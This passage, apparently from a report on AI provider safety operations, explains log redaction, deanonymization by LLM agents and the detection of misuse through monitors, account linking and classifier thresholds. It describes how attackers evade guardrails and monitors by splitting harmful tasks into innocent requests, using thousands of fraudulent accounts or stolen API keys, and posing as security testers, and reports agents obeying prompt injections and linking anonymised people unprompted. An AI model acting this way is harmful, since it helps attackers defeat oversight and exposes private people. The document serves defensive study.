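> A customer reports being charged twice for one order. She wants a reply by text message because someone at home must not learn of her plans. She works as a vet in a remote place.

This protects Ruth better than any mask, since the ferry and the twins are gone. The order number is gone too, and another run might keep the twins. The instruction leaves the model to decide what counts as identifying, and even people disagree about that. For *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to redact documents. The participants removed 89.4% of the items the researchers considered sensitive in any setting, but only 47.7% of those whose sensitivity depended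 on context. Some removed nearly all of the context-dependent items and others hardly any. The best language models averaged 0.71 on the full set of documents, where 1 is a perfect score.

Language models can fail to recognise even plain names. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, first posted in May 2025, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. Albanir, a rare Brazilian name, is one letter away from Albania. The researchers excluded names shared with a real place or thing. They used GPT-4o to write two-sentence texts that would make sense about either a person or a thing, then chose five for each type of name, which gave about 60,000 tests. For comparison, they used 200 popular American first names.

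They tested twelve language models and two dedicated tools. The table shows the share of names that some of them recognised as people.

| | Popular names | All ambiguous names | Names like organisations | Names like minerals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.6% | 86% | 65% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | 81% | 68% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 97.4% | 72% | 59% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 69% | 67% | 10% |
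| Flair, an older recogniser | 96.5% | 83% | 83% | 41% |

A filter that mistakes the name Albanir for a country may still mask it if the filter also masks places. Names that resemble minerals fared worse because the models often left them out of their results, so a filter would leave those names in the text.

Pham and colleagues built the test to be difficult. Human volunteers got only 66% right on a selection of names that models often misjudge. Newer models do better. In an addendum, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash recognised 92% to 93% of the ambiguous names without any false detections. Few messages contain such a name, but the misses repeatedly affect the same people, since Albanir has the same name in every conversation that mentions him.

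A language model may also follow instructions in the text it is redacting. If Ruth asked the assistant to keep Albanir's name exactly as spelled, the redacting model might treat that as an instruction to itself. In Clio, Anthropic's system for studying conversations in bulk, such a request raised the share of summaries that leaked an ambiguous name from about 4% to 18%.

### Consistent placeholders

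If a filter replaces every name with the same mark, a reader can't tell whether Ruth and Albanir are one person or two. Numbered placeholders solve this:

> This is PERSON-1. You charged card CARD-1 twice for order ORDER-1. Text me on PHONE-1 and don't write to ADDRESS-1, because PERSON-2 opens the mail and mustn't know I'm leaving. I'm the only vet on an island with one ferry a week, and I had twins in March.

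The shop's software keeps a table of the real values. If the model answers that it will send a text to PHONE-1, the software replaces PHONE-1 with the real number before Ruth sees the reply. The model can work without her details, and the order number is safe to mask because the shop can restore it.

Numbered placeholders distinguish people reliably only if the software matches each name to the right person. The software that Yashwant and colleagues tested gives "Andre Kowalczyk" and "Andre" different placeholders even when both names refer to the same man, and it would give two people called Andre the same placeholder.

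### How a text without names identifies someone

Every method except the rewriting leaves the last sentence of Ruth's message intact. Suppose a country has 250 million adults, of whom one in 2,000 is a vet and one in 10,000 lives on an island with a weekly ferry. If the two facts are unrelated, about 12 people fit both. If one adult in 10,000 had twins in March, the chance that any of the other 11 also did is about 0.1%. Together, the three facts almost certainly identify Ruth, although none of them is a secret or an identifier.

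Researchers have known for decades that a few ordinary details can identify a person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites an older finding that zip code, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of the US population. The work of searching used to protect most people, but language models now do that work cheaply. Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent descriptions of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with direct identifiers removed. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%) and got 25 wrong, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. All of these users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to find than most.

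Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used real interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted and published. Li traced 6 of 24 scientists who mentioned published work to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to publication and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

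*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) measured how well masking prevents models from identifying people. The study generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people, then tested several defences on 143 interviews that at least one of 12 model set-ups had already traced to the right person. Masking with Presidio reduced the average success rate from 75.1% to 62.0%, but at least one set-up still named the right person in 85.3% of the interviews. Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters, because most of the identifying information was in ordinary phrases, such as a job mentioned with a project and a time period.

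Two other defences worked better. Wen and Li trained a small model to find the phrases that had exposed people in earlier attacks, and removing those phrases cut the average to 35.1%. Replacing true details with plausible false ones cut it to 34.2%, but a log full of false details is of little use as evidence.

These figures overstate the danger to an average user, because everyone in the test had a public web page. When Wen and Li searched all 1,250 of Anthropic's published interviews, they found 43 likely matches, or 3.4%. But some people could identify a user without searching, such as an employee who grew up on Ruth's island.

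A reader can also learn a lot about someone without identifying them. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users described themselves, then had a language model infer users' country, gender and age group from the remaining messages. Its F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Its mistakes followed stereotypes. It misclassified half of the women as men and put everyone over 45 in the wrong age group, so a profile inferred from a redacted log may be wrong as well as intrusive. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes from a single conversation.

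Models sometimes identify people without being asked. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents ordinary analysis tasks involving an anonymised source and a second source with overlapping details. Claude 4.5 linked the right person in 16 of 20 cases. A provider that lets a model review redacted logs alongside billing records could accidentally undo its own redaction.

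### What redaction hides from an investigator

Replacing personal data with placeholders can make misuse hard to detect. Suppose a man asks an assistant to work out where Ruth Okafor has moved and when she leaves for work. The redacted log replaces her name with PERSON-1, so a reviewer can't tell whether she is his former wife or a character in his novel. If he asks again from two other accounts, those logs may each have their own PERSON-1, with nothing to connect them. Fraud is just as hard to detect. If someone tries a stolen card from forty accounts, it appears as CARD-1 in each log, just as an honest customer's card would.

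OpenAI warns in the model card that excess redaction can remove context that people need for review and auditing. If a provider runs its misuse classifiers on the original text and redacts only the copy it stores, redaction doesn't affect the live check. It still makes later searches across accounts less effective, and those searches are the main reason for keeping logs. If the deployer redacts requests before sending them, even the provider's live classifiers receive only placeholders for the redacted data.

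### Placeholders with a restricted key

The usual solution is to make placeholders consistent across all logs and let a few people reverse them. The provider can encrypt each value with a secret key so that the same card number always produces the same placeholder. An analyst can then see that forty accounts used one card without learning its number. If the case looks serious, an approved reviewer uses the key to recover the number.

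The key has to be secret because many kinds of personal data are easy to guess. A plain hash, like the one in the clinic's safety identifier, would also give every phone number a consistent placeholder, but someone could match placeholders to numbers by hashing every possible number. There are only 10 billion ten-digit numbers, so a computer that hashed a billion a second could try them all in ten seconds.

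Encryption protects only the personal data that the filter found. If the filter missed a name, anyone with access to the log can read it, along with other identifying details it missed, such as a mention of a ferry or twins. Using the same placeholder for a person across conversations can make matters worse, because it links facts about them. If one log mentions a vet, another an island and a third twins, the shared placeholder shows that all three details relate to the same person. Using new placeholders for each conversation would prevent this, but would also hide a stalker who returns from another account.

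Anyone who steals or misuses the key can recover every masked value. Even an honest reviewer has to decide when to use it, often without seeing the masked fact that would settle the decision. In the earlier invented example, restoring the names in every flagged conversation would expose the people in 999 harmless ones. Restoring names only when the redacted text looks suspicious would spare most of those people, but a question about when PERSON-1 leaves for work may not look suspicious until the reviewer knows who PERSON-1 is.

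## Finding misuse spread across messages, sessions and accounts

A user who asks when a particular woman leaves for work may have revealed why in another conversation or from another account. Much misuse is spread out in this way, sometimes because the user wants to get past the guardrails and sometimes because a big job takes many steps. A provider can connect the conversations, but only by keeping more of them or tying them more closely to a person.

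### Harmless questions in a harmful plan

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to burn down a house for the insurance money. A model would normally refuse to help, but the person can ask how overloaded circuits start fires, why old wiring is more dangerous and how electrical cords heat up, then combine the answers. A landlord might ask the same three questions in the same words, so a better classifier for single messages would not solve the problem.

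Researchers call this a decomposition attack. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measures how well it works on 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refuse and weak models get wrong. When asked directly, GPT-5 refused almost everything and got about 1% right. When a small open model split each question into innocent-looking parts, sent those to GPT-5 and worked out the answer from the replies, the score rose to 45%. Training the small model for this task raised it to 51%. The best conventional jailbreak reached 19%.

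Real cases can look similar even when the user isn't trying to hide anything. Brown and colleagues cite the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. According to press reports, he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

### Monitors that remember earlier messages

The obvious remedy is to also give the monitor the earlier messages. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) tested this on about 6,200 artificial transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, the user divides a harmful task into three to thirteen requests. In others, the user is innocent, but the agent obeys a prompt injection in an email or other text that a tool returns. The rest are harmless counterparts, including some in which the agent refuses.

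They tried 17 monitor configurations. Most were general language models that scored suspicion from 1 to 10 as the transcript unfolded. The main measure was AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a random harmful transcript scores higher than a random harmless one. Suppose three harmful transcripts score 9, 7 and 4, and three harmless ones score 6, 3 and 2. The harmful transcript scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

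The table shows four of the monitors, all using Google's Gemma 4 model. "Caught" is recall at a false-positive rate of at most 10%, and "on time" is explained below.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Divided requests: AUC | Caught | On time | Injected instructions: AUC | Caught | On time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Latest agent message, judging the action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
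| Whole conversation, judging its content | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | – | – |
| Whole conversation, judging the agent's action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | almost 100% | 95% |
| Suspicious quotes picked from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | almost 100% | 90% |

Giving the monitor memory raised recall on divided requests from 78% to well over 90%. The monitor without memory still did better than the fire example suggests, probably because an agent carrying out a harmful task eventually does something visibly harmful, such as emailing stolen passwords. A chatbot that only answers questions about wiring may never produce anything visibly harmful.

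The monitor that judged content performed close to chance on injected instructions. The harmless transcripts in that test contain the same malicious email as the harmful ones, but the agent ignores it. A monitor looking for alarming text finds it in both. Even at its strictest setting, the content monitor flagged 63% of the harmless transcripts, so the table has no recall for it. The monitors that judged the agent's action handled both kinds of attack.

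AUC gives a monitor full credit for a flag anywhere in the transcript, but a flag raised after the agent has sent out stolen data is too late to prevent the theft. Pramod and colleagues therefore define a harm window, which runs from when the agent first commits to anything harmful until it carries out the overall goal. In one of their transcripts, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A first flag between those points counts as on time. A flag at message 1 is too early because the agent hasn't yet done anything wrong for a reviewer to judge.

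By this measure, the best monitor was on time for only half of the divided tasks, and almost all the failures were early flags. That figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the most favourable threshold after seeing the results. Setting thresholds on separate data lowered the on-time share by about 12 percentage points on average. However, many flags missed the window by only a few messages, and an early flag can still prevent the harm. The main drawback of an early flag is that somebody may interrupt a user, or read a private conversation, before there is evidence of misuse.

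With most of the models tested, the monitors that judged actions also flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts in which the agent refused to take what would have been its first harmful action. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as mistakes and warn that they would send harmless outcomes to human review. A provider looking for dangerous people might disagree, because someone who is refused help with a crime may try again elsewhere.

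All the transcripts came from one model, and language models labelled where the harm began in the divided tasks. Two models chose exactly the same message in only 67.5% of the 40 transcripts checked. The tests also allowed far more false alarms than a large service could handle. At the earlier example's base rate of 0.1%, a 10% false-positive rate would mean more than 100 false flags for each correct one.

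Within one conversation, this kind of memory adds little to what the service already stores, because the software resends the earlier messages to the model. Across conversations, the provider has to keep the text or a record derived from it. With a 30-day log, the provider can't connect a question asked in March with one asked in May. With a 90-day log it could, but it would have to keep everyone's March conversations because it can't know in advance whose will matter.

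### A running score for each account

A provider can also keep a running total for each account. In this invented example, a classifier gives each request a score between 0 and 1, and the old total fades by a tenth whenever a new request arrives:

new total = 0.9 × old total + score of the new request.

Suppose the guardrail blocks requests that score above 0.8, and staff review accounts whose running total passes 2. The total shrinks by 10% before each new score is added. An attacker whose requests all score 0.3 never triggers the guardrail but reaches review on the eleventh request. An ordinary user whose requests score 0.05 never has a total above 0.5. A security tester whose legitimate work scores 0.3 reaches review as quickly as the attacker, so staff can use the total only to choose which accounts to examine more closely.

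*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a more elaborate score, from 0 to 100, that covers an account's activity on Claude.ai, the coding tool Claude Code and the API. It adds three parts: the threat the actor seems to pose, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such parts, so a zero in one makes the whole score zero. Because this score adds them, working malware still scores highly even if nobody has found a victim yet.

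One study scored the risk of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The number of attack techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. The median account used 16 techniques and the top-scoring account, with a score of 100, used 30, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The top-scoring account stood out because it had software that chained the techniques together with little human help. Because the study included only banned accounts, its results don't show how well the score separates attackers from ordinary customers.

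A running score lets a provider delete the conversations, but a reviewer then can't check why the score is high. Combining data from several products also creates a fuller record of a person, who may use the chat service for private worries and the coding tool for work.

### Summarising the summaries

A single number is a poor description of an agent session that lasts for hours. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described another approach in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. It was for Claude's computer-use feature, which lets the model click and type on a computer. They were worried about abuses such as click farms, which defraud advertisers with fake clicks. A request to click a button could come from a click farm or from someone testing a website, and the fraud may be visible only across many sessions.

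The method first uses a language model to condense each exchange, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted, any real-world outcome and details such as the language used. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and writes a report that describes the overall pattern of use, assesses possible harms and cites representative exchanges.

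The model also assigns a level of harm, which helps decide which reports people review. A reviewer reads the report first. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer opens the cited exchanges and a random sample of others.

Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single exchanges with the originals and rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough for judging harm and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues also call the reports on whole patterns of use highly reliable, but give no figures. Unlike an ordinary classifier, the model can flag harms that its instructions don't list, and it did so with attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Apart from tests by known red-teamers, the worst behaviour the system found was a little advertising spam, though computer-using agents were much less capable then.

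Staff read less raw text this way, but the report is still sensitive. A page that mentions someone's debts, illness and job search together can reveal more than any of the original conversations. Anthropic applies the same access controls to summaries as to the conversations. The random sample also poses a privacy risk, since it may expose exchanges that nobody found suspicious.

### An intrusion campaign run through an agent

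The account that scored 100 belonged to a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The attackers' software divided each intrusion into tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers claimed to work for security firms doing defensive tests.

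Anthropic says it eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained. The campaign made several requests per second at its peak, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In the ten days after detection, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified victims. The company doesn't say when the campaign started, so the delay before detection is unknown, but the attackers got into a handful of their targets.

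Anthropic responded by improving its classifiers and prototyping systems that would give earlier warning. An attacker who worked more slowly would presumably have been harder to notice, because the clearest signal was the amount of activity. To catch a slow campaign, a provider would need to store data for longer.

### Linking accounts

A score for one account is little use if the misuse is spread across thousands of accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). They had allegedly collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily produce.

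None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Just Security reports that three leading US developers disclosed attacks of this kind that month, so the evidence for the general pattern doesn't come from Anthropic alone.

Similarities between accounts exposed the networks. In the traffic that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. More generally, the company looks for variations of one prompt that arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Internet addresses, other request metadata and reports from industry partners helped it connect the accounts to particular companies. Providers can also look for suspicious groups by clustering similar conversations, a method covered in the section after next.

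Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax released the model it was training. But the campaign produced more than 13 million exchanges, so Anthropic did not catch it very early.

Banning accounts one at a time does little against a very large operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a campaign that the company attributes to Alibaba and that involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. The company now tries to identify the organisation behind the accounts so it can act against all of them.

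Links between accounts can identify people as well as companies. Anthropic says it used request metadata to identify specific researchers at DeepSeek, and that metadata also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The same methods could link the separate accounts someone keeps for work and for private questions. They can also wrongly link accounts that belong to different people, because a family may share a payment card and an office may share an internet address.

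Even a correct link can bring many innocent conversations under scrutiny. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in states it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

### When accounts have nothing in common

Sun, Li and colleagues built TwinGate to connect related requests without any account data. One model learns to place requests that serve the same harmful aim close together, even if their subjects differ. Another measures how similar their topics are, so that the system doesn't treat everyone who asks about wiring, for example, as part of the same harmful effort. In tests, TwinGate detected over 76% of harmful aims and flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests, which could still mean nearly 2,000 false flags per million harmless requests. The system also needs a history of everyone's requests,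 which may contain personal details even without account names.

The same lead author soon published a much less hopeful result in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a harmful task. They could belong to a single attacker, who combines the answers on a private computer, or to three strangers. If the provider's records are identical in both cases, any rule it applies to those records will treat the attacker and the strangers alike.

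They tested this with 91 artificial cyber tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of work. They allowed each defence to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the eight practical defences, including an adapted TwinGate, stopped the attacks within those limits. On types of task that were new to them, the defences that kept to the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them by the second. An imaginary defence with advance knowledge of who would combine the answers stopped every attack without blocking anyone else.

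The test is deliberately severe. Real attackers often reuse a payment card or a phrase, as the networks of fraudulent accounts did, and the researchers don't estimate how many avoid doing so. Still, the result shows that reading conversations better can't replace knowing who is behind them. A provider can check identities to find out, or make new accounts too expensive for attackers to keep opening. Anthropic already requires some users whose activity looks suspicious to verify their identity. Such checks also affect honest people who lack documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous.

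### Tips from outside

Sometimes the missing fact comes from someone who has seen the results of the misuse. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user used Claude to write radio and social media content that mostly looked like the work of a local journalist. Anthropic found the account after a tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, which investigate Russian influence operations. Anthropic then linked the user to a Russian state-aligned propaganda campaign.

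A tip lets a provider search for one operation without monitoring everyone else more closely. But a tip may come late, as with the radio station, which was already broadcasting the material every day. The provider also needs stored conversations to check the tip, and a mistaken or malicious tip could lead staff to read an innocent person's messages.

### Hidden users and divided providers

If the clinic sends 50,000 patients' requests through one account without safety identifiers, the provider keeps one history for the whole clinic instead of one for each patient. Five related questions from one dangerous user then go unnoticed among thousands of others, while questions about drugs from unrelated patients may together look like one person's plan. Identifiers would avoid both problems but would also give the provider a continuous record of each patient's questions.

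The clinic could look for misuse itself, since it knows its patients and sees what its tools do. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that applications should log documents, tool results and other steps as well as the user's prompt. Monitoring by the clinic keeps more of the investigation with the company that patients already deal with, but a small deployer may not have the staff to do it well.

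Criminals can steal a deployer's API key, the code that gives its software access to a model. The provider then attributes the criminals' requests to the deployer. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a group of data thieves who used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. It also describes a lone hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing the requests with the owners' normal traffic.

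People whose requests arrive through fraudulent accounts can also be innocent. Anthropic reports that Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. When Anthropic investigated the accounts, it found internal code and live passwords that one of those customers had shared with Kimi.

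A provider sees less of an operation that also uses other companies' models. Anthropic describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which AI personas posed as real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote the personas' messages, another company's model suggested replies for paid human workers, and an image model made the profile pictures. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed that customers were paying to talk to machines they believed were human.

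Anthropic shared its findings with the other companies. Sharing can help providers detect an operation that none of them could recognise alone, but it also sends information about users to companies they may never have dealt with, and a user wrongly suspected by one provider can come under suspicion at others. Sharing doesn't help when part of the work happens on the attacker's own computer, as in Brown and colleagues' test, because no provider has a log of that part.

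## Setting thresholds and correcting guardrails from what the logs show

In the earlier example, one conversation in 1,000 was misuse and about 8% of the flags were correct. Suppose instead that a provider handles 10 million conversations a day and one in 10,000 is misuse, so 1,000 are harmful and 9,999,000 are harmless. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 900 of the harmful conversations and 99,990 of the harmless ones. Less than 1% of those 100,890 flags are correct.

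### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Precision depends only on the base rate b, the recall r and the false-positive rate f. If these rates are the same, a detector has the same precision on a large service as on a small one, but its mistakes affect more people on the large service.

The detector correctly flags a share b × r of all conversations and wrongly flags a share (1 − b) × f. Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones gives a handier form of the earlier formula:

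correct flags ÷ wrong flags = (b ÷ (1 − b)) × (r ÷ f).

The first part is the odds of misuse before anyone has looked at the text, here 1 to 9,999. The second is the strength of a flag as evidence, here 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90. A flag multiplies the odds of misuse by 90, which still leaves them at about 1 to 111.

| Detector | Misuse flagged | Harmless flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One check, 1% false positives | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
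| One check, 0.1% false positives | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| Two independent checks, 1% false positives each | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |

In the last row, a second check of the same quality examines only what the first one flagged and multiplies the odds of misuse by 90 again. It also misses a tenth of the misuse that reaches it, so overall recall falls to 81%.

The 45% precision figure assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but in practice their mistakes overlap. Almost any classifier would flag a question about the lethal dose of a drug, whoever sends it. If the second check wrongly confirmed 30% of the harmless conversations it received, instead of 1%, about 30,000 false flags would remain and precision would be under 3%.

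*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used a word list and a moderation classifier to flag abusive and manipulative messages to chatbots, then labelled samples of the flagged messages. Of the messages that only the word list flagged, 39.5% were genuine cases. Of those that both methods flagged, 35.0% were genuine, although agreement between the two should have made the share much higher.

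The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless conversations a detector screens. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers detectors for agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUC of 0.88. With its threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, it flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of harmless sessions chosen because they were hard to tell from attacks. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every correct one. A provider with many security firms among its customers would get more of the hard cases and could see a higher proportion of false alerts.

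Test results often don't show this because half of the test examples are harmful. On such a test, the classifier from the first row of the table would have a precision of 99%. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety filter, therefore recalculates precision for services where 1%, 5% or 10% of texts are harmful. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) also recommends reporting a range, because providers rarely know the base rate precisely.

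If staff read every flag in the first row, they would open the conversations of almost 100,000 innocent people a day, or 36 million conversations a year. At one minute each, reading them would take about 210 full-time staff. This is one reason to have software review flags first, but software that makes the same mistakes as the classifier will still pass many innocent conversations on to staff.

### Where to set the threshold

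Raising the threshold spares innocent people and lets more misuse through. Suppose missing a case of misuse does harm H and reviewing a harmless conversation does harm C. If p is the probability that a conversation is misuse, review does more good than harm when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + H).

A provider that considers one missed case as bad as 999 needless reviews should therefore review anything with at least a 0.1% chance of being misuse. For spam, the ratio might be 20 to 1, which would put the threshold at nearly 5%. Nobody knows H or C exactly, but writing down estimates makes the assumptions behind a threshold explicit. The harm C also depends on what happens after a flag. Sending a request to a weaker model does an innocent user little harm, while a ban or a stranger reading the conversation does much more, so these responses shouldn't all share one threshold.

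A classifier's score can't be used as p, the probability that a conversation is misuse, without adjusting for how common misuse is. Suppose a classifier learned from examples that were half harmful, and its scores are accurate for that mix. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1. If only one real conversation in 10,000 is misuse, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%. The share of attacks that a threshold catches can also change between datasets. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* had a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, but it caught 68% on the test data.

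Anthropic deliberately set a very low threshold for Claude Fable 5's biology classifier. It launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it thought misuse of such a capable model could be catastrophic. The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

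A provider can also improve precision by checking in fewer places. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests limiting checks to points where an important decision is made, because attacks make up a larger share of the traffic there. For an AI provider, that might be just before an agent runs code on someone else's server. If one interaction in 100 is an attack, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a precision of 47.6%. Limiting checks this way also leaves more ordinary conversation unexamined, but the provider will miss any misuse that happens elsewhere.

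### The misuse that nobody flagged

To find out how much misuse a detector missed, reviewers have to read conversations that it didn't flag.

Suppose reviewers read n random conversations and find no misuse. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. So, with 95% confidence, the true rate is at most

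3 ÷ n.

To rule out a misuse rate above one in 10,000, the provider must therefore read about 30,000 private conversations and find no misuse. In the example with 10 million conversations, the detector misses 100 cases among 9.9 million unflagged conversations, or about one in 99,000. To confirm a rate that low, the provider would have to read about 300,000 conversations and find no misuse. These numbers assume that reviewers recognise every case of misuse. If they missed half, they would have to read twice as many conversations.

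The bound applies to false positives too. A filter that flags none of 300 harmless test messages could still have a false-positive rate of 1%, which is enough to make nearly all its flags wrong when misuse is rare. *SITO* therefore estimates precision cautiously, using the low end of the plausible range for recall and the high end for the false-positive rate. The ordinary estimate of precision would be 100% whenever the filter made no false flags.

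*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) shows that reading thousands of records can reveal little about how many cases a classifier misses. A language model labelled discussions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and a second system flagged labels that looked wrong. The researchers then read 4,800 discussions that the model had called non-toxic and the second system had not flagged. Four were toxic, a rate of 0.083%, with a plausible range from 0.023% to 0.213%, a ninefold spread. Misuse in the running example is much rarer than toxicity was in those discussions. At a rate of one case in 10,000, the researchers would most likely have found none.

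Reviewers can learn more from the same amount of reading by choosing more of the conversations with high scores. To avoid overestimating misuse, they then give each case a weight equal to one divided by its chance of selection:

estimated misuse = sum of (1 ÷ chance of selection) over the cases found.

Suppose 80 of the 100 missed cases are among the 100,000 conversations that scored just below the threshold. Reading a random 5,000 of those conversations would turn up about four cases. Each conversation had a one in 20 chance of being selected, so four cases in the sample would suggest about 80 in the whole group. Reading a random 5,000 from all the unflagged conversations would almost certainly turn up none.

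The other 20 cases are spread over 9.8 million low-scoring conversations. If reviewers read another 5,000 of these and find no misuse, the bound of 3 ÷ n still allows for nearly 5,900 cases, about six times the actual total for the whole service. If they find one case, they would estimate 1,960. Weighted sampling therefore works well for misuse that the classifier almost recognised, but poorly for new kinds that it doesn't recognise at all.

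The same weighting corrects an estimate based on flags. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, two detectors flagged 3.00% of users' messages. The researchers checked samples from each group of flagged messages, weighted the groups by size, and estimated that 0.90% of messages were genuine cases of mistreatment. That estimate leaves out any cases that both detectors missed.

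### From a mistake to a new guardrail

The provider uses reviewed flags and missed cases to improve the guardrail. It collects and labels the errors, then changes a rule or retrains the classifier. It runs the new version alongside the old one without acting on the new version's output, releases whichever performs better, and monitors it as traffic changes.

Providers learn about wrongful refusals more easily than about missed misuse. People complain when a guardrail refuses a harmless request, but someone who got help with a poisoning won't report the error. A provider that learns only from complaints and reviewed flags will get better at allowing harmless requests, but may not notice that it is missing more misuse. Outside tips, red-teamers and weighted samples help correct this imbalance, as does Anthropic's practice of comparing its classifiers' flags with the scores from Clio, its bulk-analysis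 system.

Labels need to be very accurate when almost all flagged conversations are harmless. In the running example, if reviewers wrongly labelled 1% of the harmless flagged conversations as misuse, they would create 1,000 false cases alongside at most 900 real ones. A classifier trained on those labels would learn what misuse looks like mostly from harmless conversations. A second reviewer could catch many of the errors, but this would expose each conversation to another person.

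Removing duplicates saves reviewers some of the work of reading flagged messages. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, 37.4% of flagged messages were exact copies of earlier ones, and 191 came from a single jailbreak template. Reviewers can label a copied jailbreak once, but they need to label each copy of a question about doses separately, because two people may ask it in the same words for different reasons.

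In a silent test, the new classifier scores live traffic but can't block anything, as in the month-long trial of Anthropic's weapons classifiers. Reviewers only need to read conversations on which the old and new versions disagree, since the rest don't affect the comparison. Suppose the new version drops 60,000 of the old flags and adds 5,000. Reviewers read 1,000 of the dropped conversations and find one case of misuse, which suggests about 60 cases lost. They read 1,000 of the added ones and find 12, which suggests about 60 gained. The new version seems to catch as much misuse as the old one with 55,000 fewer flags.

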